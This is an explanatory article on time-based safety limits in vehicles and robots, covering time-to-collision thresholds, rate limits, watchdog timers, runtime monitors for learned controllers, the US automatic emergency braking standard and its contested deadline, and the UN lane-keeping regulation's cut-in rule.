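# Time-based safety limits in autonomous vehicles and robots: collision thresholds, rate limits and watchdog timers

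## What a time-based safety limit is

A time-based safety limit is a rule, expressed in seconds or per second, that determines when something else restrains or overrides the control system of a vehicle or robot. For example, a car brakes automatically when a collision is less than a set number of seconds away. A steering computer changes the torque on the wheel by no more than a set amount per second. A drone turns for home when it has received no radio message for a set number of seconds. Engineers have long applied such limits to hand-written control software. They now also apply them to learned policies, which are controllers trained on data to map sensor readings to actions.

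Time-based safety limits fall into three types. A collision threshold uses the predicted time left until an impact, so it is only as reliable as its sensors. A rate limit checks the controller's own commands and ignores the surroundings, so it allows a slow, steady turn into a wall. A sign-of-life deadline checks only whether messages keep arriving, so a program can meet every deadline even if its output is wrong.

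### Time to collision and the time a stop needs

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stopped car 50 m ahead. The time to collision (TTC) is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, which here is 50 / 20 = 2.5 s. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), a law on emergency braking in trucks and buses, defines TTC this way, as a value "at an instant in time". TTC is not a forecast of when the cars will touch, because their speeds may change. FAME's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, defines it as the time before a collision if the speeds do not change.

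That assumption matters most when one car follows another. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, 10 m apart. The gap is not closing, so the TTC is infinite, although the second car is plainly too close. The time gap, which is the time the following car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead at its present speed, is only 0.5 s and does show the danger. Now the leading car brakes at 8 m/s². One second later it has slowed to 12 m/s while the following car is still at 20 m/s, the distance has shrunk to 6 m, and the TTC is 6 / 8 = 0.75 s. By then equally hard braking cannot prevent the crash, because the following car needs 25 m to stop and has only 15 m, made up of the 6 m between the cars and the 9 m the leading car will still travel.

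A car braking at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², that is 25 m, which the car would cover in 1.25 s without braking. To avoid hitting a stopped car, it must therefore start braking before the time to collision (TTC) falls to 1.25 s. This minimum TTC equals v/2a, so it depends on both speed and grip. At 30 m/s with the same deceleration, it is almost 1.9 s. At 20 m/s on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it is 2.5 s, so a car with a TTC of 2.5 s would have to brake at once. A single TTC threshold therefore can't suit every speed and road surface.

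Delays push the threshold up further. Say the sensors and software need 0.3 s to recognise the stopped car and send the brake command, during which the car covers 6 m. Brakes do not bite fully at once either. If the deceleration builds up evenly over half a second, the car needs about 5 m more than with instant braking. The total is now 36 m, or a TTC of 1.8 s. (The delays are invented for the example, but every real system has both.)

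### Limits on how fast a command may change

Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, describes how quickly braking builds up and is measured in metres per second cubed. Going from no braking to 8 m/s² in half a second is a jerk of 16 m/s³. Designers often want less, for the sake of passengers or a load, but the car must then start braking earlier. If they halve the jerk to 8 m/s³, the brakes take a full second to reach full force, the stop takes nearly 41 m, and the car must begin braking at a TTC of about 2 s.

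A jerk limit is one kind of rate limit, which caps how much a command may change per second. In every control cycle, the software compares the new request with the last command it sent and moves the command toward the request by at most a fixed step. With a cap of 50 units per second and 100 cycles per second, the step is half a unit. If the request jumps from 0 to 100, the command takes two seconds to catch up.

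The rule exists to provide those two seconds. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2019), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a hybrid car whose computer receives a good accelerator pedal signal that it cannot confirm. The car may still deliver full power, but the power builds up more slowly than normal, so the driver has more time to react if the car does something unexpected. This kind of rate limit slows a wrong command without making it smaller, so the car will eventually carry out the full command if nobody intervenes while the power is building.

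### Deadlines for a sign of life

A watchdog timer is a timer that triggers a reset or shutdown unless the monitored software restarts it in time. CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide for developers of a Linux system for cars, walks through an example in which an application must write to a timer on the hardware at regular intervals. If the application crashes, if the operating system halts, or if the program merely becomes too slow, the write does not come and the timer runs out. An external timer has the advantage that it keeps counting when the computer it monitors has frozen. (Stricter kinds of watchdog also reject a restart that comes too early or carries a wrong answer.)

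Separate machines can do the same job with a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals only to show that the sender is still working. Code that runs only when a message arrives cannot detect a missing one. *Maxwait* (2026), a paper on timing in distributed systems, addresses this problem in an emergency braking program that uses lidar and radar. A timer triggers the program's reaction, rather than the arrival of sensor data, so the reaction runs within a bounded time whether or not the data arrived, and it can call a fault handler if they did not. In a door controller, the same design detects missing messages even if the whole network fails, provided the door's own computer is still running.

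Suppose a sender transmits a heartbeat every 100 ms and the receiver acts after 300 ms without one. The receiver then detects a failed sender between about 200 and 300 ms after the failure. The delay is longest if the sender fails just after a heartbeat and shortest if it fails just before the next one is due. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 4 to 6 m in that time.

### The budget they share

A limit from any of the three families helps only if it fits into the time available:

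time to detect + time to react + time to reach the safe state < time until harm

The safe state is the condition a system enters when a limit trips, and it need not be a standstill. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), which found the standards inconsistent on the term, defines it as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". Becker and colleagues list safe states that carmakers commonly use, including ignoring requests from cruise control and automatic braking, holding propulsion torque at or below its level just before the fault, and cutting torque to zero. A loss of power can look the same from outside whether it is a hazard or a safe state, but Becker and colleagues point out that in a safe state the change is controlled and the driver is told about it.

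For the car approaching a stopped car, the budget should be counted in TTC rather than clock time, because slowing down also delays the collision. Braking from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 s by the clock, as long as the entire TTC, yet a car that brakes at once stops with half the distance to spare. Its average speed during the stop is half the initial speed, so braking uses only 1.25 s of TTC. By the same reasoning, the half-second build-up uses 0.25 s. With 0.3 s for recognition and command, the total is 1.8 s, against 2.5 s until harm.

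Functional safety, the field concerned with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, has its own names for the parts of the budget. They come from ISO 26262, the field's main standard for road vehicles. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (Mauser and Wagner, 2024) explains them. The fault detection time interval covers detecting a fault and confirming that it is real. The fault reaction time interval runs from there until the vehicle is in its safe state. Their sum, the fault handling time interval, must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to the earliest moment it can cause a hazardous event if nothing intervenes.

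The braking example is not an exact fit, because a stopped car on the road is not a fault. The guideline volume of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning systems and excludes their nominal performance. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, except that the time limit for a working braking system starts with the traffic situation, while a watchdog's starts with a failure inside the machine.

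Detection can take up much of the time available. According to a Texas Instruments microcontroller manual, checks should be frequent enough to fit the fault tolerant time interval. If a check runs every 100 ms and the software waits for two bad results in a row, a fault that appears just after a check can last 200 ms before the software responds. If the fault would cause harm after 500 ms, less than 300 ms remain to reach the safe state. Spreading a function over many computers adds further delay, as Mauser and Wagner note, while running it on one computer saves time but creates a single point of failure.

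The fault tolerant time interval, on the right-hand side of the inequality, is harder to determine than the left-hand side. Becker and colleagues would take it from established industry data and, where there are none, have the system reach the safe state as fast as its technology allows. Their safety goal for unwanted acceleration still has "TBD" in place of both the acceleration in metres per second squared and the time in seconds. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, write that the industry records precisely when a fault occurs but relies on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. They propose a collision hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, speed, acceleration and road conditions. Testers inject a fault and measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold, and the shortest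 time measured becomes the interval. This makes the measurement repeatable, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Why engineers like such simple rules

A time limit is often just one subtraction or division and one comparison, so a reviewer can read all of it. It is also easy to test. With a watchdog timer, for example, a tester can cut the heartbeat and time the shutdown. The limit works without a model of how the main controller makes decisions, which matters most when the controller is a large neural network that nobody can check line by line.

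The Simplex architecture is the general form of this idea. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that typically brings the system to a halt, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second. A time-to-collision (TTC) threshold is about the simplest such monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats enforcement during operation as a practical complement to testing and verification, especially when a learned system cannot yet be completely verified.

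The appeal for developers is partly economic, because if the safety argument rests on the monitor alone, they can retrain or replace the learned part without making the argument again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), an early draft, describes this benefit and warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions it depends on. The braking example shows one way that retraining can invalidate the safety argument. A threshold of 1.8 s is enough at 20 m/s, but if the retrained controller drives at 30 m/s, the car needs about 2.4 s and the unchanged monitor acts too late.

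A monitor can also fail because it shares inputs with the main controller. If both use the same camera, the monitor will miss any pedestrian the camera misses, even if its logic is different. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copying a component does little against design faults, because all the copies share them, whereas different algorithms or kinds of sensor have fewer failures in common.

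### Acting too late and acting without need

Any threshold can make a car brake too late or brake unnecessarily. With a threshold of 1.8 s, the example car stops just short of the obstacle on a dry road but hits it on a wet one. A threshold of 3.1 s (2.5 s for the braking and about 0.55 s for the delays) would also prevent the collision on the wet road, but the car would then brake hard even when the driver has seen the stopped car and is about to change lanes. This is a false activation, an intervention when there was no real danger, and it can cause harm if another car is following half a second behind.

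The EU regulation on trucks and buses requires warnings to give the driver time to react without becoming a nuisance, and emergency braking may not begin while the time to collision (TTC) is above 3.0 s.

Setting a deadline or a rate limit involves the same trade-off. The receiver that waits 300 ms for a heartbeat tolerates two lost messages in a row. If it waited only 150 ms, one lost message would stop the machine. If it waited a full second, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s could travel up to 20 m before anything reacted to the sender's failure. A tight rate limit on steering reduces the effect of a sudden fault, but it also restricts a sudden swerve when one is needed.

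Better sensors can reduce both errors, but requiring more confirmation usually reduces one and increases the other. ISO's guideline volume uses the example of an airbag, where the hazard is firing without a crash. One possible design has two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, and the airbag fires only if both circuits close. A single faulty circuit then can't set off the airbag on an ordinary drive, but a single circuit that fails to close can keep it from firing in a crash.

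## Automatic emergency braking: at what time to collision a car brakes itself

Most drivers encounter the trade-off between acting too late and acting unnecessarily through automatic emergency braking (AEB). An AEB system estimates the time to collision (TTC) with whatever is in the car's path, and brakes when the TTC is short and the driver has done too little. Honda launched the first commercial system in Japan in 2003, according to the American Automobile Association's track study *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024). Twenty years later, 89% of new vehicles sold in the US had AEB.

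### From the first sensor reading to full braking

Radar measures the distance to an object from the travel time of the echo and the closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. A single camera measures neither directly, but it can supply a TTC because the image of a car grows as the car gets closer. The TTC equals the width of the image divided by its growth rate. If the image widens from 100 to 104 pixels in a tenth of a second, it is growing by 40 pixels per second and the TTC is 2.5 s. A one-pixel error in the second measurement would change the calculated TTC to 2 s or 3.3 s.

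An estimate from one pair of images is therefore too uncertain to justify braking. Tracking software follows each object over many readings, smooths out the errors and predicts whether the object will be in the car's path. The smoothing takes time, during which the car keeps moving. A second kind of sensor can help confirm that the object is there, and AAA reports that 69% of car models in the US in 2023 combined a long-range radar with a camera.

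As the TTC falls, the system moves from warning to braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the May 2024 US rule that is to make AEB compulsory on new cars, defines three functions. Forward collision warning alerts the driver with sound and light. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, and dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

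Carmakers often split automatic braking into a partial and a full stage. In an example with invented thresholds and no delays, a car travels at 20 m/s toward a stopped car. A warning sounds at a TTC of 3 s, when the cars are 60 m apart. If the driver does nothing, partial braking at 3 m/s² begins at 2.2 s, or 44 m. Without partial braking, full braking at 8 m/s² would have to begin 0.95 s later, at 25 m, for the car to stop in time. With partial braking, full braking can wait 1.75 s, until the car is under 14 m away and travelling at under 15 m/s. The extra 0.8 s gives the driver more time to react and the software more time to confirm that the obstacle is real. If there turns out to be no obstacle, the driver behind has only had to respond to mild braking.

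### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

A car that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* must start before the TTC falls to v/2a, as in the earlier example of the stopped car. The formula also holds for an obstacle that moves at a constant speed, if *v* is the closing speed:

last moment to brake = v / 2a

A driver can also steer around the obstacle. A car that accelerates sideways at *b* for *t* seconds moves ½bt² to the side. If it has to move sideways by a distance *s* to get clear, it must start at a TTC of

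last moment to steer = √(2s / b)

This formula does not include speed, so a 2 m sidestep at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 s both on a side street and on a motorway. Braking at 8 m/s², however, must start earlier the faster the car closes in.

| Closing speed | Last moment to brake | Distance at that moment | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 4 m | 0.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 12 m | 0.9 s |
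| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 31 m | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 48 m | 0.9 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.3 s | 82 m | 0.9 s |

The two limits meet near 51 km/h. Below that speed, a system can wait until the driver can no longer avoid the collision by steering and still stop the car in time, so it rarely needs to interrupt a driver who has the situation under control. This probably helps explain why AEB began as a low-speed technology.

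At 100 km/h the order is reversed. Braking must begin at about 1.7 s, while steering still works at 0.9 s. With the delays of the earlier example, recognising the obstacle and building up brake pressure add about 0.55 s of TTC, so the system must commit to braking at about 2.3 s, when the obstacle is still 64 m away. For the next 1.4 s, a driver about to change lanes and a driver looking at a phone may produce exactly the same radar and camera readings. If the system brakes in both cases, the first driver experiences a false activation. If it waits until 0.9 s, it avoids that false activation, but the second driver hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s (70 km/h), even with full braking from that moment.

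Distance also makes it harder to tell what lies in the car's path. On a gentle curve with a radius of 500 m, the road 64 m ahead is about 4 m to the side of a straight line, which is more than the width of a lane. If the software misjudges the curve, a car parked at the roadside can seem to be directly ahead. At 25 m, the distance that corresponds to 0.9 s, the offset is only about 0.6 m. Pedestrians are even less predictable, since someone walking at 1.4 m/s can cover 3 m in 2.3 s or stop at the kerb. Uber dealt with such false alarms in its test cars by delaying emergency braking for one second, and this choice came under scrutiny after a fatal crash in 2018.

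### Thresholds taken from human drivers

The formulas show when it is too late to brake, but not how early a driver would accept automatic braking, so engineers turned to human data. In the 1990s, researchers debated whether TTC values of 3 to 4 s marked the boundary between normal driving and a situation that was no longer under control. Such values suit a warning, because a driver needs time to notice it and move a foot to the pedal, but they are far too early for hard automatic braking in a city. At 50 km/h, a TTC of 4 s means a distance of 56 m, and the car needs only 12 m to stop.

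Studies of last-second braking address the question more directly. Volunteers drive toward a vehicle or a dummy and brake at the last moment they consider safe, and the researchers record the TTC when braking begins. A system that brakes earlier than this mostly interrupts people who were going to brake anyway. The method's weakness is that the volunteers expect the obstacle, unlike a distracted driver.

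Dozza, Boda and colleagues (2020), in *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?*, studied ordinary driving rather than last-second braking. They asked 94 volunteers to drive in a simulator as if on their way home from work. In each of 39 runs, a pedestrian crossed the car's path at an intersection. The researchers varied seven factors, including the car's speed (20 or 60 km/h), the pedestrian's speed and size, the lane width and whether there was a zebra crossing. Testing all combinations would have taken 128 runs per person, so they chose 32 that still separated the effects of the individual factors, though not all the interactions between them. They added seven runs for repetition and comparison.

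When drivers responded depended most on how early they could see the pedestrian and on the pedestrian's time to arrival, which is the time the pedestrian still needs to reach the middle of the intersection. Pedestrian size, lane width and the zebra crossing made no significant difference. The effect of the pedestrian's time to arrival counts against a threshold based on the car's TTC alone. If a car is 2 s from the crossing point, drivers respond differently to a pedestrian who will get there in 1 s than to one who needs 4 s.

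The simulator was simple, with a gaming wheel and a projector, and the volunteers soon learned that somebody would cross. During the experiment, 46% of them changed how much they slowed by braking and how much by lifting off the accelerator. The results are therefore better evidence for which factors matter than for the exact second at which a car on the road should act. Dozza and colleagues also warn that if Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, rewards very early intervention in its tests, the calculated safety benefit will look large but rest on unrealistic assumptions about what drivers will tolerate.

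### When the car ahead brakes

The assumption of constant speed does the most damage in dense, fast traffic. Two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 15 m apart, so the time gap is half a second and the TTC is infinite. Then the leader brakes at 6 m/s². After *t* seconds the closing speed is 6t and the gap has shrunk to 15 − 3t², which gives

TTC = (15 − 3t²) / 6t

With a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 s, the system triggers about 1.2 s after the leader starts braking, when the gap is 10.7 m and the closing speed is 7.2 m/s. In the 0.3 s before the follower's brakes act, the gap falls to 8.3 m and the closing speed rises to 9 m/s. The follower then brakes at 8 m/s², but the leader is still braking at 6 m/s², so the closing speed drops by only 2 m/s each second. The cars collide about a second later with a speed difference of about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

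To avoid the crash, the follower would have had to start braking within 1.12 s of the leader, and so decide to brake within 0.82 s. At 0.82 s, the TTC was still 2.65 s. Raising the threshold to 2.65 s would prevent this crash but make cars brake too early in many other cases. For example, a driver might come up behind a car that is 13 m ahead and travelling at a constant speed, 4.9 m/s slower. The distance, closing speed and TTC are the same as in the first case, but braking could wait until the TTC was 0.3 s. The only difference is that the car ahead is not slowing down, which TTC does not take into account.

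An extended version of TTC includes it. If *d* is the gap, *v* the closing speed and *a* the rate at which the closing speed is rising, the time to collision is the solution of d = vt + ½at²:

extended TTC = (√(v² + 2ad) − v) / a

In the example, this value drops from infinity to 2.24 s the moment the leader brakes, then falls by one second per second. It reaches the same 1.5 s threshold after 0.74 s. With the delay, the follower begins to brake after 1.04 s, and the cars come no closer than about 2 m.

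The improvement depends on knowing the leader's deceleration. Radar supplies speed, so the software has to calculate acceleration from changes in speed, which amplifies small errors in the readings. Heavier smoothing removes the errors but adds delay. An extra delay of 0.1 s would use up the 2 m, and the cars would collide at about 1.4 m/s. The extended TTC also assumes that the leader will keep braking. A lead driver who brakes hard for 0.8 s and then releases the pedal would still trip the threshold, although the ordinary TTC at that point is 2.7 s and nobody is in immediate danger.

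Another variant calculates how hard the follower would have to brake, which the system can compare with what the tyres and brakes can deliver. As long as both cars are still moving when the gap stops shrinking, the required deceleration is the leader's deceleration plus v²/2d. In the example, it reaches 8 m/s² after 1.12 s, the same last moment as before. Unlike a fixed time threshold, required deceleration adjusts to speed, but calculating it and judging whether the car can achieve it require estimates of the leader's deceleration and road grip.

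NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a November 2024 reply to petitions against the rule, describes a test of this kind in the American standard. Both cars travel at up to 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m apart, and then the leader brakes. If the gap is 12 m and the leader brakes at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), a car with a plain TTC threshold of 1.5 s, a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 8 m/s² would hit the leader at about 12 km/h. In NHTSA's track tests of 2023 models, one car avoided contact in all the other vehicle and pedestrian tests but touched the decelerating leader in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less. Another avoided contact in all its runs at 80 km/h with a 12 m gap.

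A car cutting in from the next lane also has no TTC to compare with a threshold until the software places that car in its own vehicle's path. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping has a separate rule for cut-ins.

### Results on the track and on the road

AAA tested older (2017 and 2018) and newer (2024) versions of three mid-sized SUVs, the Subaru Outback, the Nissan Rogue and the Jeep Grand Cherokee. Each drove toward a stationary soft dummy car on a closed course. Across tests at 12, 25 and 35 mph (19, 40 and 56 km/h), the older cars avoided 51% of the collisions and the newer cars avoided all of them. The older cars' avoidance rate fell from 73% at 12 mph to 47% at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph.

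AAA then raised the speed for four vehicles that had avoided collisions in the slower runs. Three of them avoided the dummy at 45 mph (72 km/h). At 55 mph (89 km/h), every run ended in an impact or had to be aborted. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 55 mph needs about two and a half times the distance it needs at 35 mph, and its sensors must recognise the obstacle from correspondingly farther away.

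The sample is small and the scenario is the simplest there is. The older cars had also covered between 72,000 and 113,000 miles, against at most about 4,000 for the newer ones, so AAA could not fully separate the effect of better technology from that of less worn hardware. However, newer cars also did better in NHTSA's tests. Of eleven cars tested in 2020, three avoided a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 45 mph. Of six 2023 models from six manufacturers, one avoided contact at least once in every vehicle test that the new standard requires. NHTSA also cites a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that used a stationary vehicle at a test speed of 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models.

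Track tests don't measure how many crashes AEB prevents in traffic, where drivers often brake first and late automatic braking can still make a crash less severe. The IIHS estimated in 2020 that AEB reduces crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead by 50%, and in 2022 that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. AAA cites reductions of up to 49% in rear-end crashes from NHTSA studies and 38% for low-speed AEB from a 2019 federal study.

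These estimates are large enough to establish that AEB is worth having, but they are weaker evidence for a more demanding standard. The 2020 estimate is based on systems from years when the carmakers' voluntary commitment and NHTSA's rating programme both tested AEB at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). NHTSA points out that most deaths and injuries happen above that speed. At those higher speeds, the sensors must detect obstacles from farther away, and a car can still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to avoid it by braking.

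### Braking for nothing

Nobody has published a reliable rate of false activations per mile. Carmakers argued in 2024 that stricter performance requirements would make false braking more common. NHTSA replied that the carmakers had supplied no data on how likely or how large such an increase would be, and that it knew of no source for such data. The available evidence consists of complaints, recalls and defect investigations, which show that false braking happens but not how often.

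Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner heavy trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. Some trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026. It is hard to judge from 18 complaints how often this happens without knowing the number of trucks and the miles they drove, and many drivers may never report an event that ended well. Truckers who commented on a separate proposal for heavy vehicles described false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. A system that looks far ahead on a bend would make errors like the one with guardrails.

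For cars, NHTSA mentions several investigations and recalls in which a manufacturer named the risk of being hit from behind by a following vehicle. In the example of the two cars at 30 m/s, if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, a follower half a second behind with a plain TTC threshold still hits it. False braking also makes drivers less accepting of AEB. The American car dealers' association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB.

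### The American standard and the carmakers' objection

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 lets manufacturers choose the time to collision (TTC) at which a car brakes, as long as the car does not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy in front of it in tests at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). In November 2024, NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from the vehicle test to make clear that the test does not assess when the brakes come on. The EU rule for trucks and buses, by contrast, caps the TTC at which emergency braking may start at 3.0 s.

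In the 2023 proposal, the top speed of 62 mph applied to tests in which the car's brake pedal was also pressed, but not hard enough to avoid the crash. If the pedal was not pressed, the top speed was 50 mph (80 km/h). NHTSA kept most of the proposal in the final rule. Outside the tests, AEB must operate at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles and 45 mph (73 km/h) for pedestrians, but it is not guaranteed to prevent the crash. The standard also requires pedestrian tests in the dark, two tests for false activation and a warning light for malfunctions. Except on police vehicles, manufacturers may not install a switch solely to turn AEB off. The system may turn itself off in some situations, such as when the car is towing a trailer.

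NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of 354 million dollars. It puts the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider. It argued that one car passing each test at least once does not show that a whole fleet can pass every time. In NHTSA's own research with three vehicles at up to 40 km/h, the TTC at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 s. Manufacturers must allow for such variation by making cars brake earlier. For one test, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the Alliance presented a simulation in which the car had to respond within 0.35 s, which is faster than a human driver behind it could react.

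Other companies raised objections about prediction. Honda gave the example of a parked car on the outside of a bend. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen argued that pedestrians often change their path to avoid a collision. Honda and Nissan also wrote that the requirements ignore that a driver may steer clear. At 100 km/h, a driver can still do so between 1.7 and 0.9 s before a collision.

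NHTSA answered that steering works only if there is another lane, enough room in it and a driver able to carry out the manoeuvre at speed. This is a fair point, because a car that has moved 2 m sideways while accelerating at 5 m/s² is also travelling sideways at 4.5 m/s, and the driver has to stop that motion. The agency added that the rule does not specify what AEB must do when a driver steers, so a carmaker may cancel the braking then. This helps a driver who has already turned the wheel, but not one who was going to turn it half a second later.

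Toyota and Volkswagen asked that cars be allowed to touch the target at up to 10 km/h. This would let a car that brakes from 80 km/h at 8 m/s² start braking only about 0.02 s later, because it covers just the last half metre of its stop at less than 10 km/h. A delay of 0.15 s, the variation that the Alliance cited, would lead to an impact at about 26 km/h. NHTSA calculated that the concession would result in 2,192 additional minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death a year in pedestrian crashes. It valued this harm at 179.1 million dollars, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian AEB under the rule.

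Several other companies and suppliers asked for a much larger change, which would require systems to avoid collisions entirely at low speeds but only to reduce speed at higher ones. One suppliers' association proposed 25 mph as the dividing line. At high speed, a system could then wait to brake until the driver could no longer steer around the obstacle. A car traveling at 80 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h, but the system would interrupt drivers who were in control less often.

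Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many false activations there would be, which neither side knows. In its cost-benefit analysis, NHTSA assumed the rate would stay the same as in today's cars. It acknowledged that dropping this assumption would lower the estimated benefit, but thought the extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh benefits so much larger than the costs. It also preferred to deal with false braking case by case through recalls. The Alliance objected that false braking would be a side effect of the standard itself, like the injuries from early airbags, and that NHTSA should fix the standard. NHTSA rejected the comparison because early airbags had to inflate with dangerous force to pass their test, whereas no test requires a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

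### The proposal to move the deadline to 2031

NHTSA changed only details of the rule in November 2024. According to the National Law Review, the president of the Alliance called this "a disastrous decision", and in January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. The court suspended the case the following month at the request of the new Trump administration's Department of Transportation. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years.

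On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a notice of proposed rulemaking that would move the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment.

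In 2024, NHTSA treated the rapid improvement between 2020 and 2023 models as proof that carmakers could comply by 2029, but its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has since said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 models for the agency's rating programme, cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In the notice, as quoted by Land Line, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them. FenderBender's *2026 Tesla Y is First Vehicle to Pass new NHTSA ADAS Benchmark* reports that, in the meantime, a Tesla Model Y became the first car to pass the rating programme's new driver-assistance tests, which include pedestrian braking but are not the tests of FMVSS 127.

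Safety advocates replied the same day. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of this alliance of consumer, health and insurance groups, called the extension an "unnecessary delay". She argued that the industry had already received more than five years, that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB, and that the government was at the same time speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. AEB hardware is therefore widespread, but the 90% figure includes systems that carmakers designed for tests at 25 mph, so it is not evidence that the cars can pass. If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives a year is right, even a partial delay in equipping new cars would mean more deaths, though the press release does not estimate how many.

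The proposal also includes a request for performance data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which NHTSA said in 2024 it could not find. Carmakers can best provide this data because they can record how often their systems brake and whether anything was in the car's path.

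## The UN regulation on automated lane keeping: a cut-in threshold and a handover deadline

Unlike an AEB system, which intervenes while a person is driving, an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) does the driving itself, and the person behind the wheel may look away until the system signals them to take over. It therefore needs one set of time limits for dealing with other traffic and another for handing back control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), or R157, contains both. National authorities use it to approve new vehicle types.

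R157 originally allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for vehicles that can change lanes on their own to reach a safe stopping place. Drivers may switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

### How far behind the car must stay

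At speeds up to 60 km/h, R157 sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead. For cars and vans, the gap is 1.0 s (2 m) at 7.2 km/h and grows by about 0.1 s for every 10 km/h, reaching 1.6 s (26.7 m) at 60 km/h. For buses and heavy trucks, it rises from 1.2 to 2.4 s over the same range. Above 60 km/h, the country's traffic rules apply.

A constant time gap would be enough if all vehicles braked equally hard, because the follower would lose only the distance it covers before its brakes act. If the leader brakes harder, the follower also needs room for the difference in stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. For example, a leader braking at 10 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in 13.9 m, while an ALKS car braking at 6 m/s² needs 23.1 m. Subtracting the difference from the 26.7 m gap leaves 17.4 m for delays, or 1.04 s of driving. At 7.2 km/h, the same calculation leaves 0.93 s. Because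 the time gap increases with speed, the system has about a second to react at either speed. With a fixed gap of 1.0 s, it would have only 0.44 s at 60 km/h.

The time gap covers the case where TTC is least useful, when two cars are travelling at the same speed and the leader suddenly brakes. R157 requires the ALKS car to avoid hitting the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. This requirement does not apply if the leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance.

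### The cut-in formula

For a slower vehicle that cuts in, R157 has a separate rule. The ALKS car must avoid the collision if

TTC at lane intrusion > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed. Lane intrusion is the moment when the outside of the intruder's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

The first term, v/2a with a deceleration of 6 m/s², is the last moment to brake given in the previous section. It applies here because the intruder holds its speed. The second term is a delay of 0.35 s, during which the car keeps closing in at full speed.

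If an ALKS car is travelling at 60 km/h and a vehicle cuts in ahead of it at 20 km/h, the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. Braking accounts for 0.93 s of the time to collision (TTC) and the delay before braking for 0.35 s, so the threshold is 1.28 s, or 14.2 m at that closing speed. The gap shrinks by 3.9 m before the car brakes and by 10.3 m while it brakes, reaching zero just as the car slows to the other vehicle's speed.

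| Closing speed | TTC threshold | Distance at lane intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29 m |
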